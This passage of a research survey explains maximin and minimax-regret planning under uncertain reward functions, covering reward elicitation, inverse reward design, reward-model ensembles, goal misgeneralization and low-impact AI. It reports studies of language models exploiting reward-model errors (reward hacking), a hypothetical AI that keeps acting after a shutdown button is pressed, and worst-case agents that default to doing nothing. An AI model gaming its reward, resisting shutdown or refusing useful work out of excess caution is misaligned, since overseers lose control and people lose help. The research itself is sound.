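Regan and Boutilier ran the same tests with maximin policies. Except at the very beginning, the program that minimized regret had a higher guaranteed score than the programs that maximized that score directly, because it had asked more useful questions. Its policies also came much closer to the best policy under the user's true rewards.

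In a second test, the agent divided three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed. This process had 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total. With the same heuristic, the maximin program's questions covered 68%. Each regret calculation took less than 3 seconds with the faster version of the subproblem.

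These results show that an agent may need to know only a small part of its goal to act well, but the simulated users made this easy because they always had an answer and it was always correct. A town council may not always have an answer. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

### How hard the problem is

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, showed that computing a minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. By contrast, Huang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a maximin policy over a convex set of reward functions in polynomial time. To find the worst case for a given policy, a maximin planner only has to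 minimize r·f, which is linear in r, while a regret planner also has to find the best rival policy.

This difficulty does not affect an agent with a short list of readings, as long as it knows how the world works and may randomize. For each reading, it can solve a decision process to find the best possible value v. It can then solve one linear program that includes the constraint v − r·f ≤ δ for each reading. The problem is hard when the plausible reward functions form a region with too many corners to list.

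If the agent may not randomize, computing the policy can be hard even with only two readings. Suppose the agent has a hundred crates of different values, and for each crate it must serve one reading at the other's expense. Its largest regret is smallest when it divides the total value as evenly as possible between the readings, and dividing a list of numbers this way is NP-hard. An agent that tosses a coin for each crate gets an even split on average without any calculation.

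A similar contrast appears in worst-case planning when rewards can deviate from their expected values in only a limited number of states. Earlier work showed how to compute the best randomized policy efficiently, but Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward, at the end of the process, can deviate.

### Using policies that are best for some reward

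The slow part of Regan and Boutilier's 2009 algorithm was the search for the adversary's reply. They sped up this search in their 2010 paper by noticing that the rival policy the adversary chooses is always optimal for some feasible reward function. They call such policies nondominated. This is a stricter condition than not being dominated in the library table. P and L meet it because each is the best option under at least one reading. S is best only under some blends of the readings, so it meets the condition if those blends are feasible.

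If a computer already has a list of these policies, it can solve a small linear program for each one to find the reward function under which that policy beats the agent's by the most. In tests with 3 to 7 states, this took about a tenth as long as the 2009 method.

Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm builds the list of nondominated policies, starting with one. For each policy on the list, it considers changing the action in one state. If the changed policy would beat every policy on the list under some feasible reward function, the algorithm adds the best policy for that function. It stops when no such change remains.

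The number of nondominated policies depended mainly on the reward function's dimensions (how many independent numbers it contained) rather than on the number of states. In processes with 64 states, there were on average about 10 nondominated policies when the reward had 4 dimensions, 760 with 6, and 6,116 with 8. The time to find them rose from about 5 seconds to more than 22 hours.

A partial list of policies may be enough, however. With 256 states and a 6-dimensional reward, 500 policies gave an error of less than 2% in minimax regret. Finding them took under two hours, but the program could do this before any user arrived. Each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

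*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a faster way to find the nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal in one region of the space of rewards, and the algorithm finds new policies by crossing each region's borders into the neighboring regions. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of policies. On processes with 64 states and a 3-dimensional reward, an approximate version took 22 seconds on average to get within 5% of the minimax regret, while πWitness took 357 seconds.

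### Preparing several policies

All of these algorithms look for a single policy to use under every reading. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent prepare k policies and choose one once it learns which model of the world is true. One of its motivating cases is a rescue team that can train for only a few plans before it sees which roads a disaster has blocked. The regret of a set of policies under a given model is the regret of its best policy under that model.

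In the library example, the best single option without lotteries has a largest regret of 3. If the agent prepares to do either P or L and learns the right reading before it acts, its regret is 0. A third plan would not reduce regret further, because either P or L is best under each of the three readings.

Lutz and colleagues found a similar result in larger problems. Their program, KAPS, divides the possible models into groups and searches for the best deterministic policy for each group, discarding any partial solution that can't beat the best one found so far. Across six kinds of test problem, regret always fell most when the number of policies rose from one to two. In two of the six, the second policy eliminated regret.

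They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even when k is 1. They built a set of models from a logical formula so that a single policy has zero regret in all of them only if the formula can be true. KAPS took roughly 100 seconds or less on a maintenance problem with about 500 states and on another version with 100 possible models. With k = 1, it proved its answer optimal within five minutes on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for the earlier exact method.

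An agent may have to start acting before it knows which model is true. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing a set of policies in advance and letting the agent switch between them as it gathers evidence. In one example, a motor slips by an unknown amount. The largest regret is 1/4 with a single setting, 1/16 with a choice of three settings and 1/64 with a choice of five. These figures assume that the agent ends up with the best available setting, and they ignore what it loses while finding out which one that is.

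Engelen and colleagues study uncertainty about how the world behaves, which an agent can reduce by watching what happens. Watching wouldn't show the library agent which reading of its goal is right, so preparing several policies would help only if someone told it the right reading.

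## What happened when machines planned for the worst of several reward functions?

Regan and Boutilier's programs began with a set of feasible reward functions and narrowed it by questioning a simulated user. Other experimenters first had to find out which reward functions were plausible, either by inferring them from an engineer's instruction or by training several networks to predict what people prefer. Another group already knew the correct reward function and used minimax regret to make an agent learn the right goal from it.

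### Inverse reward design

The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which treats the reward function written by its engineer, Alice, as evidence about the one she wanted, scores a path by adding up features, such as the number of cells of dirt, grass and lava, each multiplied by a weight. Alice wrote one set of weights, and the robot wants to know the true set. It starts from a formula for the weights she would probably write:

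P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β · V)

The training world is the one Alice had in mind when she wrote the weights. V is the value, judged by the true weights, of the behavior that the written weights produce in that world. A larger β means a more skillful designer. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the weights Alice wrote.

To compute the probabilities exactly, the robot would have to compare Alice's function with every function she could have written and solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares her function with a random sample of alternatives. The other computes how a robot following her function would behave in the training world, treats this behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers her goal from the demonstrations.

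The robot samples weights from its distribution, in which the weight on lava is as uncertain as it was at the start, and chooses the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest. This is the maximin rule, with the sampled weights as the plausible readings of the robot's goal.

A robot that maximized its average score over the same sample could drive across lava. Because the score is a weighted sum, averaging it over many sets of weights gives the same result as planning with the average weights. If the plausible weights on lava are positive as often as they are negative, their average is close to zero, and the robot would have little reason to avoid it. The maximin robot avoids lava because at least one set of weights in its sample penalizes it heavily.

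Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the maximin robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared it with a robot that followed Alice's written function literally, and counted the runs in which each robot entered a lava cell. There were four versions of the test:

- In the simplest version, the robot could tell all the terrain types apart, including lava, but nothing in training had given it a reason to care about lava.
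- In another, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other.
- In the third, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, with no label for the terrain. Alice's function was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- In the last, a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, so it had no way to recognize lava as something new.

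The maximin robot entered lava substantially less often than the literal one, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only in a bar chart, without percentages. In the version with two sets of sensors, the literal robot could drive to a lava cell that looked like the target, while the maximin robot went to the cell that both sets identified as the target. Both robots did worse with the classifier, because a map has many cells and the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

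The robot can apply the worst case in two ways. It can score a whole path under each set of weights and take the lowest total, or it can take the lowest score at each step and add these up. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and the robot has never seen either. Under one set of weights, lava scores −5 and ice scores +5, and under another the scores are swapped. The path totals 0 under both sets, but the step-by-step method gives it −10.

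The step-by-step method lets the adversary change the reward function between steps, which led to the wrong choice in the example with two crates of books. But in Lavaland it kept the robot out of lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because the robot had only a small sample of weights. If the adversary must keep one reward function for the whole path, the robot is protected only when a single set of weights in the sample is suitably pessimistic about every kind of cell. With the step-by-step method, each kind of cell only has to look bad under some set. If this explanation is right, the extra caution made up for a poor sample, and a robot with a better one might not need it.

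Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention two other complications. The results depended on which outcome they used as a common reference point for the sampled reward functions, and a maximin robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. No robot in the experiment maximized average reward over the inferred distribution, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from maximin.

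*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) included a robot that planned for the worst of several reward functions. It built on an earlier method in which the robot asks a person which of several reward functions leads to the best behavior in a single training world. In the new version, the robot collects a batch of the worlds it meets in use, chooses one question for the whole batch, and gets a separate answer for each world. It updates its probabilities after each answer and carries them over to the next batch, so if lava first appears in the third batch, the robot can learn then what people think of it.

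While it is still learning, the robot scores each cell either by its lowest reward under a sample of weights, or by its average reward minus a penalty for how much the rewards vary. Liampas set up these cautious planners alongside one that maximized the average reward and one that knew the true function. Liampas reports that the method learned the true function more efficiently and accurately than earlier methods and adapted quickly to new features. Some of this success presumably came from asking the designer questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also expected to be the key to handling a badly specified goal.

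### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them. After a while, the predicted score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

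One possible defense is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each answer the lowest of their scores. This applies maximin to one answer at a time, much like the robot's step-by-step method. The reward models differ less than the readings in the library table do, because they all estimate the preferences of one particular group of people.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this defense with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the true reward. They trained five much smaller reward models, typically with 44 million parameters each, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers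 flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much.

They compared the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, using two methods of optimization. In one, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers, all three ensembles did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average eventually led to overoptimization, but the lowest score and the disagreement penalty did not.

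The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Here, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times as large to eliminate overoptimization, and the quality of the answers fell.

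Disagreement among the reward models helps explain these results. When the language model trained on the average of five scores with noisy labels, the variance between the scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. The language model was apparently finding answers that some reward models overrated. With the disagreement penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less benefit in using the lowest score. They used real human preferences for summaries and for an assistant's answers. For each task and size, they trained 25 reward models, five on each of five base models they had trained from scratch. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when two built on different base models picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

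The table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling beat an answer from the original language model. A larger reward model judged each comparison. Each group of five contains reward models built on five different base models.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Average of five | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
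| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Five reward models always did better than one. Taking the lowest of the five scores beat averaging them only on summaries with the smallest models, and by only 0.6 points. Eisenstein and colleagues judged taking the lowest score worse overall than the alternatives. They suggested that cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller models because those models' scores varied more. That would fit the results of Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious rules had the clearest advantage over averaging when a quarter of the labels were corrupted.

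### Errors that every reward model shares

Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works if at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases in which all five reward models overestimate it. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. The summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When they trained a model to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

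These figures come from training on the average of the five scores, but the individual reward models produced similar changes. Training on the lowest score would not have helped much, because if all five reward models overrate lists, the lowest score is also too high. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models can disagree usefully about answers close to their training data and still make the same mistake about answers far from it. Training a language model tends to push it toward those unfamiliar answers.

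*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to solve math problems without an answer key. Four language models, including the one in training, judged whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average of their judgments. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved at first. With more training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened when the model was the only judge of its own solutions.

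A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favorable to averaging. As the number of reward models n grows, the outcome of training on their average approaches the outcome of training on the true reward, with an error proportional to 1/√n. Using four times as many reward models would halve the error. The error shrinks this way only if the reward models' mistakes cancel out, and a shared preference for lists prevents that.

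Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that nobody can detect a mistake that all the judges share from the scores alone. Suppose five judges each give an answer a score of 8. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 6 and every judge may be adding 2 points because it contains a list. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the judges go wrong.

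Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much averaging can help when mistakes are partly shared. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² with average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If five judges' scores each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has variance 0.6σ², so averaging removes only 40% of the variance. Even a thousand judges would leave about half of it. In one test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

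They then compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 GSM8K problems. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 solutions, and the panel picked one. The panel picked a correct solution for 13 problems (10.8%) when it used the lowest score and 12 (10.0%) when it used the average. The best single judge picked correctly for 9 (7.5%). Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so the panels had few correct answers to find, and the test is too small to show whether the lowest score is better than the average.

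A larger set of reward functions might catch mistakes that a few similar reward models share. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the agent guards against the worst of all the reward functions that have a chosen degree of correlation with the one it was given. The researchers compare this approach with reward ensembles on language models, and also use it in simulated environments, including traffic control and a pandemic. Such a broad set barely constrains the reward in situations that never appear in the data, so the researchers assign each of these situations a fixed minimum reward. The worst-case score therefore depends partly on the number they chose.

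### Minimax regret when the goal is known

The experiments described so far all used maximin or a close relative of it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied regret in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, but applied it to a different problem. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns to competently pursue the wrong goal because the wrong goal and the right one led to the same behavior in training. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese anywhere else.

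The experimenters know that the goal is the cheese, and they reward the mouse for reaching it wherever it is. The adversary can't change the goal, but it chooses the maze, including where the cheese goes, and looks for mazes where the mouse does much worse than the best possible mouse. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will move it.

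Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of mazes. Suppose the total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce this mouse, though the theorem doesn't show that it must. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets afterwards, and it loses more than C points each time it ignores the cheese, its average will be more than 0.9C below the best.

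Their second theorem is that if a mouse's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the permitted mazes. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal, with zero regret, in every maze. The smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore zero, so a mouse within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every maze.

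This argument doesn't carry over to the library, because the agent there can't see which reading is correct and no single option is best under all three. The lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 3, or 2 with a lottery. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, of ε plus the smallest achievable regret, for agents that can't fully see their situation. The library agent is in a similar position. If it came within ε of the best lottery, it could be sure only that its expected score was within 2 + ε of the best available.

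The researchers tested both kinds of training in three types of small maze. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The test mazes have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time on keys it doesn't need. They varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all.

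To teach the right goal, ordinary training needed about 10% of its mazes to be revealing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Regret-based training needed fewer. The simpler version stored the mazes where the mouse's estimated regret was highest and trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also created new mazes by randomly changing the stored ones. In the corner task, both versions taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of the mazes were revealing.

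The most advanced version worked in all three tasks even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing. But to calculate regret, the adversary has to know the best possible reward in each maze, and this version got the exact figure from a program that solved the maze. Such a program would rarely be available in practice.

Without that help, the adversary estimated the best possible reward in a maze as the highest the mouse had ever earned there. This worked badly in the key task because chests are scarce in the revealing mazes, and a mouse that hasn't yet learned to go for them rarely earns much there by chance. The estimate is then low, so the mouse's regret seems low too, and the adversary has no reason to choose such a maze. In this task, the version that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training when it had to rely on these estimates.

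The methods also failed when revealing mazes were too rare for the adversary to find. If there were none, the simpler version could never store one, and the more advanced version could succeed only if its random changes could turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied maximin in this setting, with an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse's expected reward is lowest. They showed that maximin can still lead to the wrong goal if some mazes offer little reward to any mouse. The adversary can choose a maze where the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing about corners from it. The mouse's regret there is zero because no other mouse could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret would choose a different maze. The copies column of the library table separates maximin from minimax regret for the same reason.

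The experiments support using minimax regret to find situations that an agent handles badly, provided someone can say what handling them well would mean. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare mazes that separate the right goal from the wrong one, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just those cases. They leave uncertainty about the true goal in those cases to future work. For the library agent, a town with a scanner is the equivalent of a maze that separates the goals, and the agent doesn't know how the town would score the result.

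## Why do worst-case rules so often recommend doing nothing?

The robot in Lavaland stayed off the lava because at least one plausible reward function penalized crossing it. But almost any change to the world looks bad under some plausible reading of a goal, so an agent that plans for the worst reading will often choose to do nothing.

### How one reading can block an action

The effect is easiest to see when every reading gives the status quo a score of zero. Any other option then has a lowest score above zero only if every reading prefers it to the status quo, so a maximin agent acts only when the readings are unanimous. In the library, L is the status quo, and subtracting its scores from each column gives this table:

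| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | −4 | 6 | 5 | −4 |
| S: scan and store | −1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| L: leave all as it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin rejects storing the books because doing so loses 1 point on copies, even though it gains 4 on texts and 2 on access. It would do the same if the loss were a hundredth of a point and the gains were a thousand. The agent would act only on something that helps under all three readings, such as fixing a leak that was soaking the books and keeping readers out.

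The more readings there are, the harder it is to find a change that all of them favor. If each reading independently had an even chance of favoring a change, three readings would all favor one change in eight, and ten would all favor one in 1,024. Readings of the same goal usually agree more often than that, because they all have to fit the same instruction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same effect in a choice between two actions. If the second action scores zero under every set of weights, the robot takes it unless the first scores above zero under every sampled set. They consider this a fault when the zero is an accident of the feature encoding. But they see an advantage in deliberately scoring the robot's starting position zero, because a robot that has learned little about its goal will then try to stay there.

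### Making inaction the default on purpose

Some researchers want a powerful AI to have this kind of caution. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) look for a general definition of low impact, so that even an AI with a simple or dangerous goal would not change the world extensively. The danger comes from whatever the goal leaves out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

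Maximin offers one way to build a low-impact AI. The designer lists the utility functions that might be right and adjusts each one so that it gives an expected score of zero if the AI shuts down at once. The AI then chooses its policy π by

max_π min_v E[v(X) | O; π]

where v is one of the listed utility functions, X is the outcome, and O is the set of observations the designer gives the AI at the start. Shutting down scores zero under every v, so the chosen policy scores at least zero under every v too. Whichever utility function on the list is right, the AI's actions should be no worse on average than shutting down. The guarantee may leave it with nothing to do except shut down, for example if the list contains a utility function and its exact opposite.

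The zero point in this design is the future the AI expects without its own involvement, which may differ from the present. If people would otherwise build a better AI, stopping them counts as a loss under any listed utility function that the better AI would have served. But the AI has to estimate how likely people are to succeed, which is very hard.

The observations O are meant to stop the agent from trading losses in one possible world against gains in another. Suppose the library agent doesn't know which of two equally likely towns it works for. A plan would gain 10 on copies and lose 4 on texts in the first town, and do the reverse in the second. On average it gains 3 under both readings, so the agent approves it. But people in the first town know where they live, so they can expect a loss of 4 on texts. The guarantee therefore holds from their point of view only if the agent knows everything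 relevant that they know. Nobody can write all of that down, and an agent that reasoned poorly from what it was told might make the same mistake.

### Adding a main goal

To get useful work from such an AI, the designer can add a main goal u with a small weight ε, so that the AI maximizes

ε · E[u(X)] + min_v E[v(X)]

If shutting down also scores zero on u, the expected loss under any reading is at most ε times the expected gain on u. Suppose u is the texts reading. Storing the books then scores 4ε − 1, pulping them scores 6ε − 4, and leaving them alone scores 0. The agent leaves the books alone if ε is less than 0.25, stores them if ε is between 0.25 and 1.5, and pulps them if ε is greater than 1.5.

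This addition makes it harder to stop the AI. If someone presses a shutdown button, the AI may take this as evidence that u is the wrong goal and become more cautious, provided its designer built it to interpret the button that way. But by then it may have done some damage pursuing u. An agent that has stored the books has already lost a point on copies. If it now gives texts little weight, it can raise its lowest score by fetching the books back and repairing them, so it may do that instead of stopping. A powerful AI that tried to undo its earlier effects on the world could be dangerous. A smaller ε limits the damage, but only if the AI estimates its losses correctly, and whoever pressed the button may not trust its estimates.

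### Learning without a prior

A maximin agent can act on evidence about its goal without first assigning probabilities to the possible readings. Suppose there are two readings and three options. The first option scores 5 under the first reading and 0 under the second, the second option does the reverse, and the third scores 3 under both. With no evidence, the agent takes the third option, which guarantees a score of 3.

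Now suppose the agent will see a signal that identifies the correct reading 75% of the time, whichever reading that is. Following the signal gives an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either reading, so maximin recommends following it. The agent needs to know how accurate the signal is under each reading, but not how likely each reading is. Maximin would recommend following any signal that is right more than 60% of the time under each reading.

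The maximin agent in the library ignored the former councillor because it already had the best available option under the copies reading. Evidence helps a maximin agent only if it can raise the score of the reading with the lowest score. In the example with two readings, following the signal raises both scores.

Learning of this kind conflicts with the guarantee based on O. A signal is informative only if it would probably be different under a different reading. If the agent can already tell from its starting information what the councillor will say, his answer will be the same under every reading, and the agent will learn nothing from it. Designers who give the agent more information at the start, to make the guarantee sound, therefore reduce how much it can learn later about its goal.

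### What the caution costs

The caution that keeps a maximin robot off lava would also keep it away from the pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. The best-known criticism of this caution concerns people's choices. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would use maximin to choose its principles. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst result of choosing Chicago is death, while the worst result of choosing New York is a poor job. Maximin therefore recommends New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, you could never cross a street,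 drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi argued that maximin goes wrong because it violates a continuity requirement. If the probability of a crash fell from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the case for flying would become stronger, but maximin's advice would stay the same. He agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but argued that it does so only when maximizing expected utility would do about as well.

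Harsanyi also objected to how maximin divides resources. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Rawls's principle gives the drug to the second patient because that patient is worse off. A maximin agent has a similar problem when it divides a budget among readings. If preserving copies costs far more than improving access, most of the money will go to copies, even if a small share of it would greatly improve access.

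The flight example is persuasive partly because everyone knows that crashes are rare. Someone who had no idea how often planes crash might sensibly stay in New York, and the library agent similarly doesn't know how likely the copies reading is. But an agent often has some reason to think one reading less likely than another. Harsanyi's objection then applies, because under a worst-case rule a far-fetched reading can block an action as easily as the most natural one.

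### Is minimax regret less timid?

Subtracting L's scores from each column leaves every regret unchanged, because the best score in a column falls by the same amount as the others. The largest regret is still 6 for doing nothing and 3 for storing the books, so minimax regret recommends storing them. Minimax regret counts the gains that the agent gives up by doing nothing as losses, whereas maximin ignores them. If there is only one alternative to the status quo, minimax regret recommends it when its largest gain under any reading exceeds its largest loss.

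*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two options and two possible environments. The first option scores 0 in both environments, and the second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first option because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

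They also prove a more general result, which relies on three assumptions:

- Every outcome counts as either a success or a failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of scores within either group.
- Some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

Under these conditions, a minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. Call the gap C. The policy in the third assumption has regret below C in every environment, because it and the best policy for that environment either both succeed or both fail. The largest regret of the minimax-regret policy is therefore also below C. If the minimax-regret policy failed where success was possible, its regret there would be at least C, which is a contradiction.

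Maximizing the average does not guarantee this kind of success. In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, which counts as a success. Each of the five alternatives scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, for an average of 80. An agent that weights the environments equally will therefore choose an alternative and fail in one environment. Minimax regret chooses the policy that always scores 75, because its largest regret is 25 and each alternative's is 100.

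Dennis and colleagues tested the rules by training agents to find their way to a goal while an adversary placed the obstacles. As in the mouse's mazes, an adversary that minimized the agent's reward could make the goal unreachable. Their method, PAIRED, trained a second agent and rewarded the adversary for environments where the second agent did much better than the first, which was possible only if the goal was reachable. On new layouts designed by a person, agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the reward-minimizing adversary.

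The theorem does not apply to the library, because no gap in its table separates successes clearly from failures. Minimax regret is still bolder than maximin there, but that isn't always an advantage. If the agent could only pulp the books or leave them alone, minimax regret would recommend pulping them, because pulping could gain at most 6 and lose at most 4.

### When some regret is unavoidable

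In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse could see the whole maze, so a single policy could have zero regret everywhere. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study the case where no policy can. Some of their mazes are T-shaped, with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, so it can only guess. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so its expected regret is 1. In ordinary mazes, it can see what it needs to and earn up to 0.9, so its regret never exceeds 0.9.

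The largest regret is therefore 1 whether the agent solves every ordinary maze or none, so minimax regret doesn't distinguish between the two cases. An adversary looking for the highest regret will keep choosing T-shaped mazes even after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their solution is to apply the rule repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the environments in which the adversary tests it.
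2. Fix what the agent does in every situation it could meet in those environments.
3. Let the adversary choose only from the remaining environments, and minimize the largest regret there by changing what the agent does in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every environment.

In the maze example, the agent first learns to guess in T-shaped mazes and then to solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues proved that the final policy keeps the original guarantee on its largest regret. Each round also lowers or leaves unchanged the largest regret in the environments the adversary has not yet used.

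Researchers compared ReMiDi with the usual regret-based training on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. An adversary chose whether to show the agent the correct lever. Rewards and penalties were ten times as large when the answer was hidden, so the usual training used almost only those games, where both methods succeeded about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, but the agent with the usual training did not, because it had rarely practiced that version.

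Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to include unavoidable regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations could arise in each environment, and this may be impractical outside small simulations.

The library has the same defect. Suppose the agent could also store the books carelessly, scoring 1 on copies, 7 on texts and 7 on access. Its regret would be 3 under every reading, while the regrets of S, careful storage, are 1, 2 and 3. Both have a maximum regret of 3, so if the agent must choose a single option, minimax regret ranks them equally. Repeating the rule, as ReMiDi does, wouldn't help, because that improves the agent's behavior only in situations it can distinguish from the worst ones, and the library looks the same whichever reading is right. The agent could discard careless storage because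 S dominates it. It could also break the tie by comparing the second-largest regrets, 2 and 3, which Beukman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Softer rules

Another way to make maximin less timid is to count more than the worst score. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 giving some weight to the best score as well:

H(a) = α · max_r r(a) + (1 − α) · min_r r(a)

With α = 0 this is maximin, and a larger α makes the agent more optimistic. When L scores zero under every reading, S scores 5α − 1 and P scores 10α − 4. The agent leaves the books alone if α is below 0.2, stores them if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and pulps them if it is above 0.6.

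Hurwicz's rule ranks options using only their best and worst scores. An option that gains 4 under nine readings and loses 1 under the tenth therefore ranks equally with one that gains 4 under one reading and loses 1 under the other nine. Harsanyi's objection still applies, because an extremely unlikely reading can set the lowest score.

A second approach is to average the scores over the worst few percent of cases. People who manage financial risk call this conditional value-at-risk, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite it among the methods for cautious planning. Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally likely sets of weights, and an action scores 1 under 999 of them and −10 under the last. Maximin rejects the action. The average over the worst 5%, or 50 sets of weights, is (49 − 10)/50 = 0.78, so this rule accepts it. If the single bad score were below −49, the average would be negative, so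 this rule would reject the action too.

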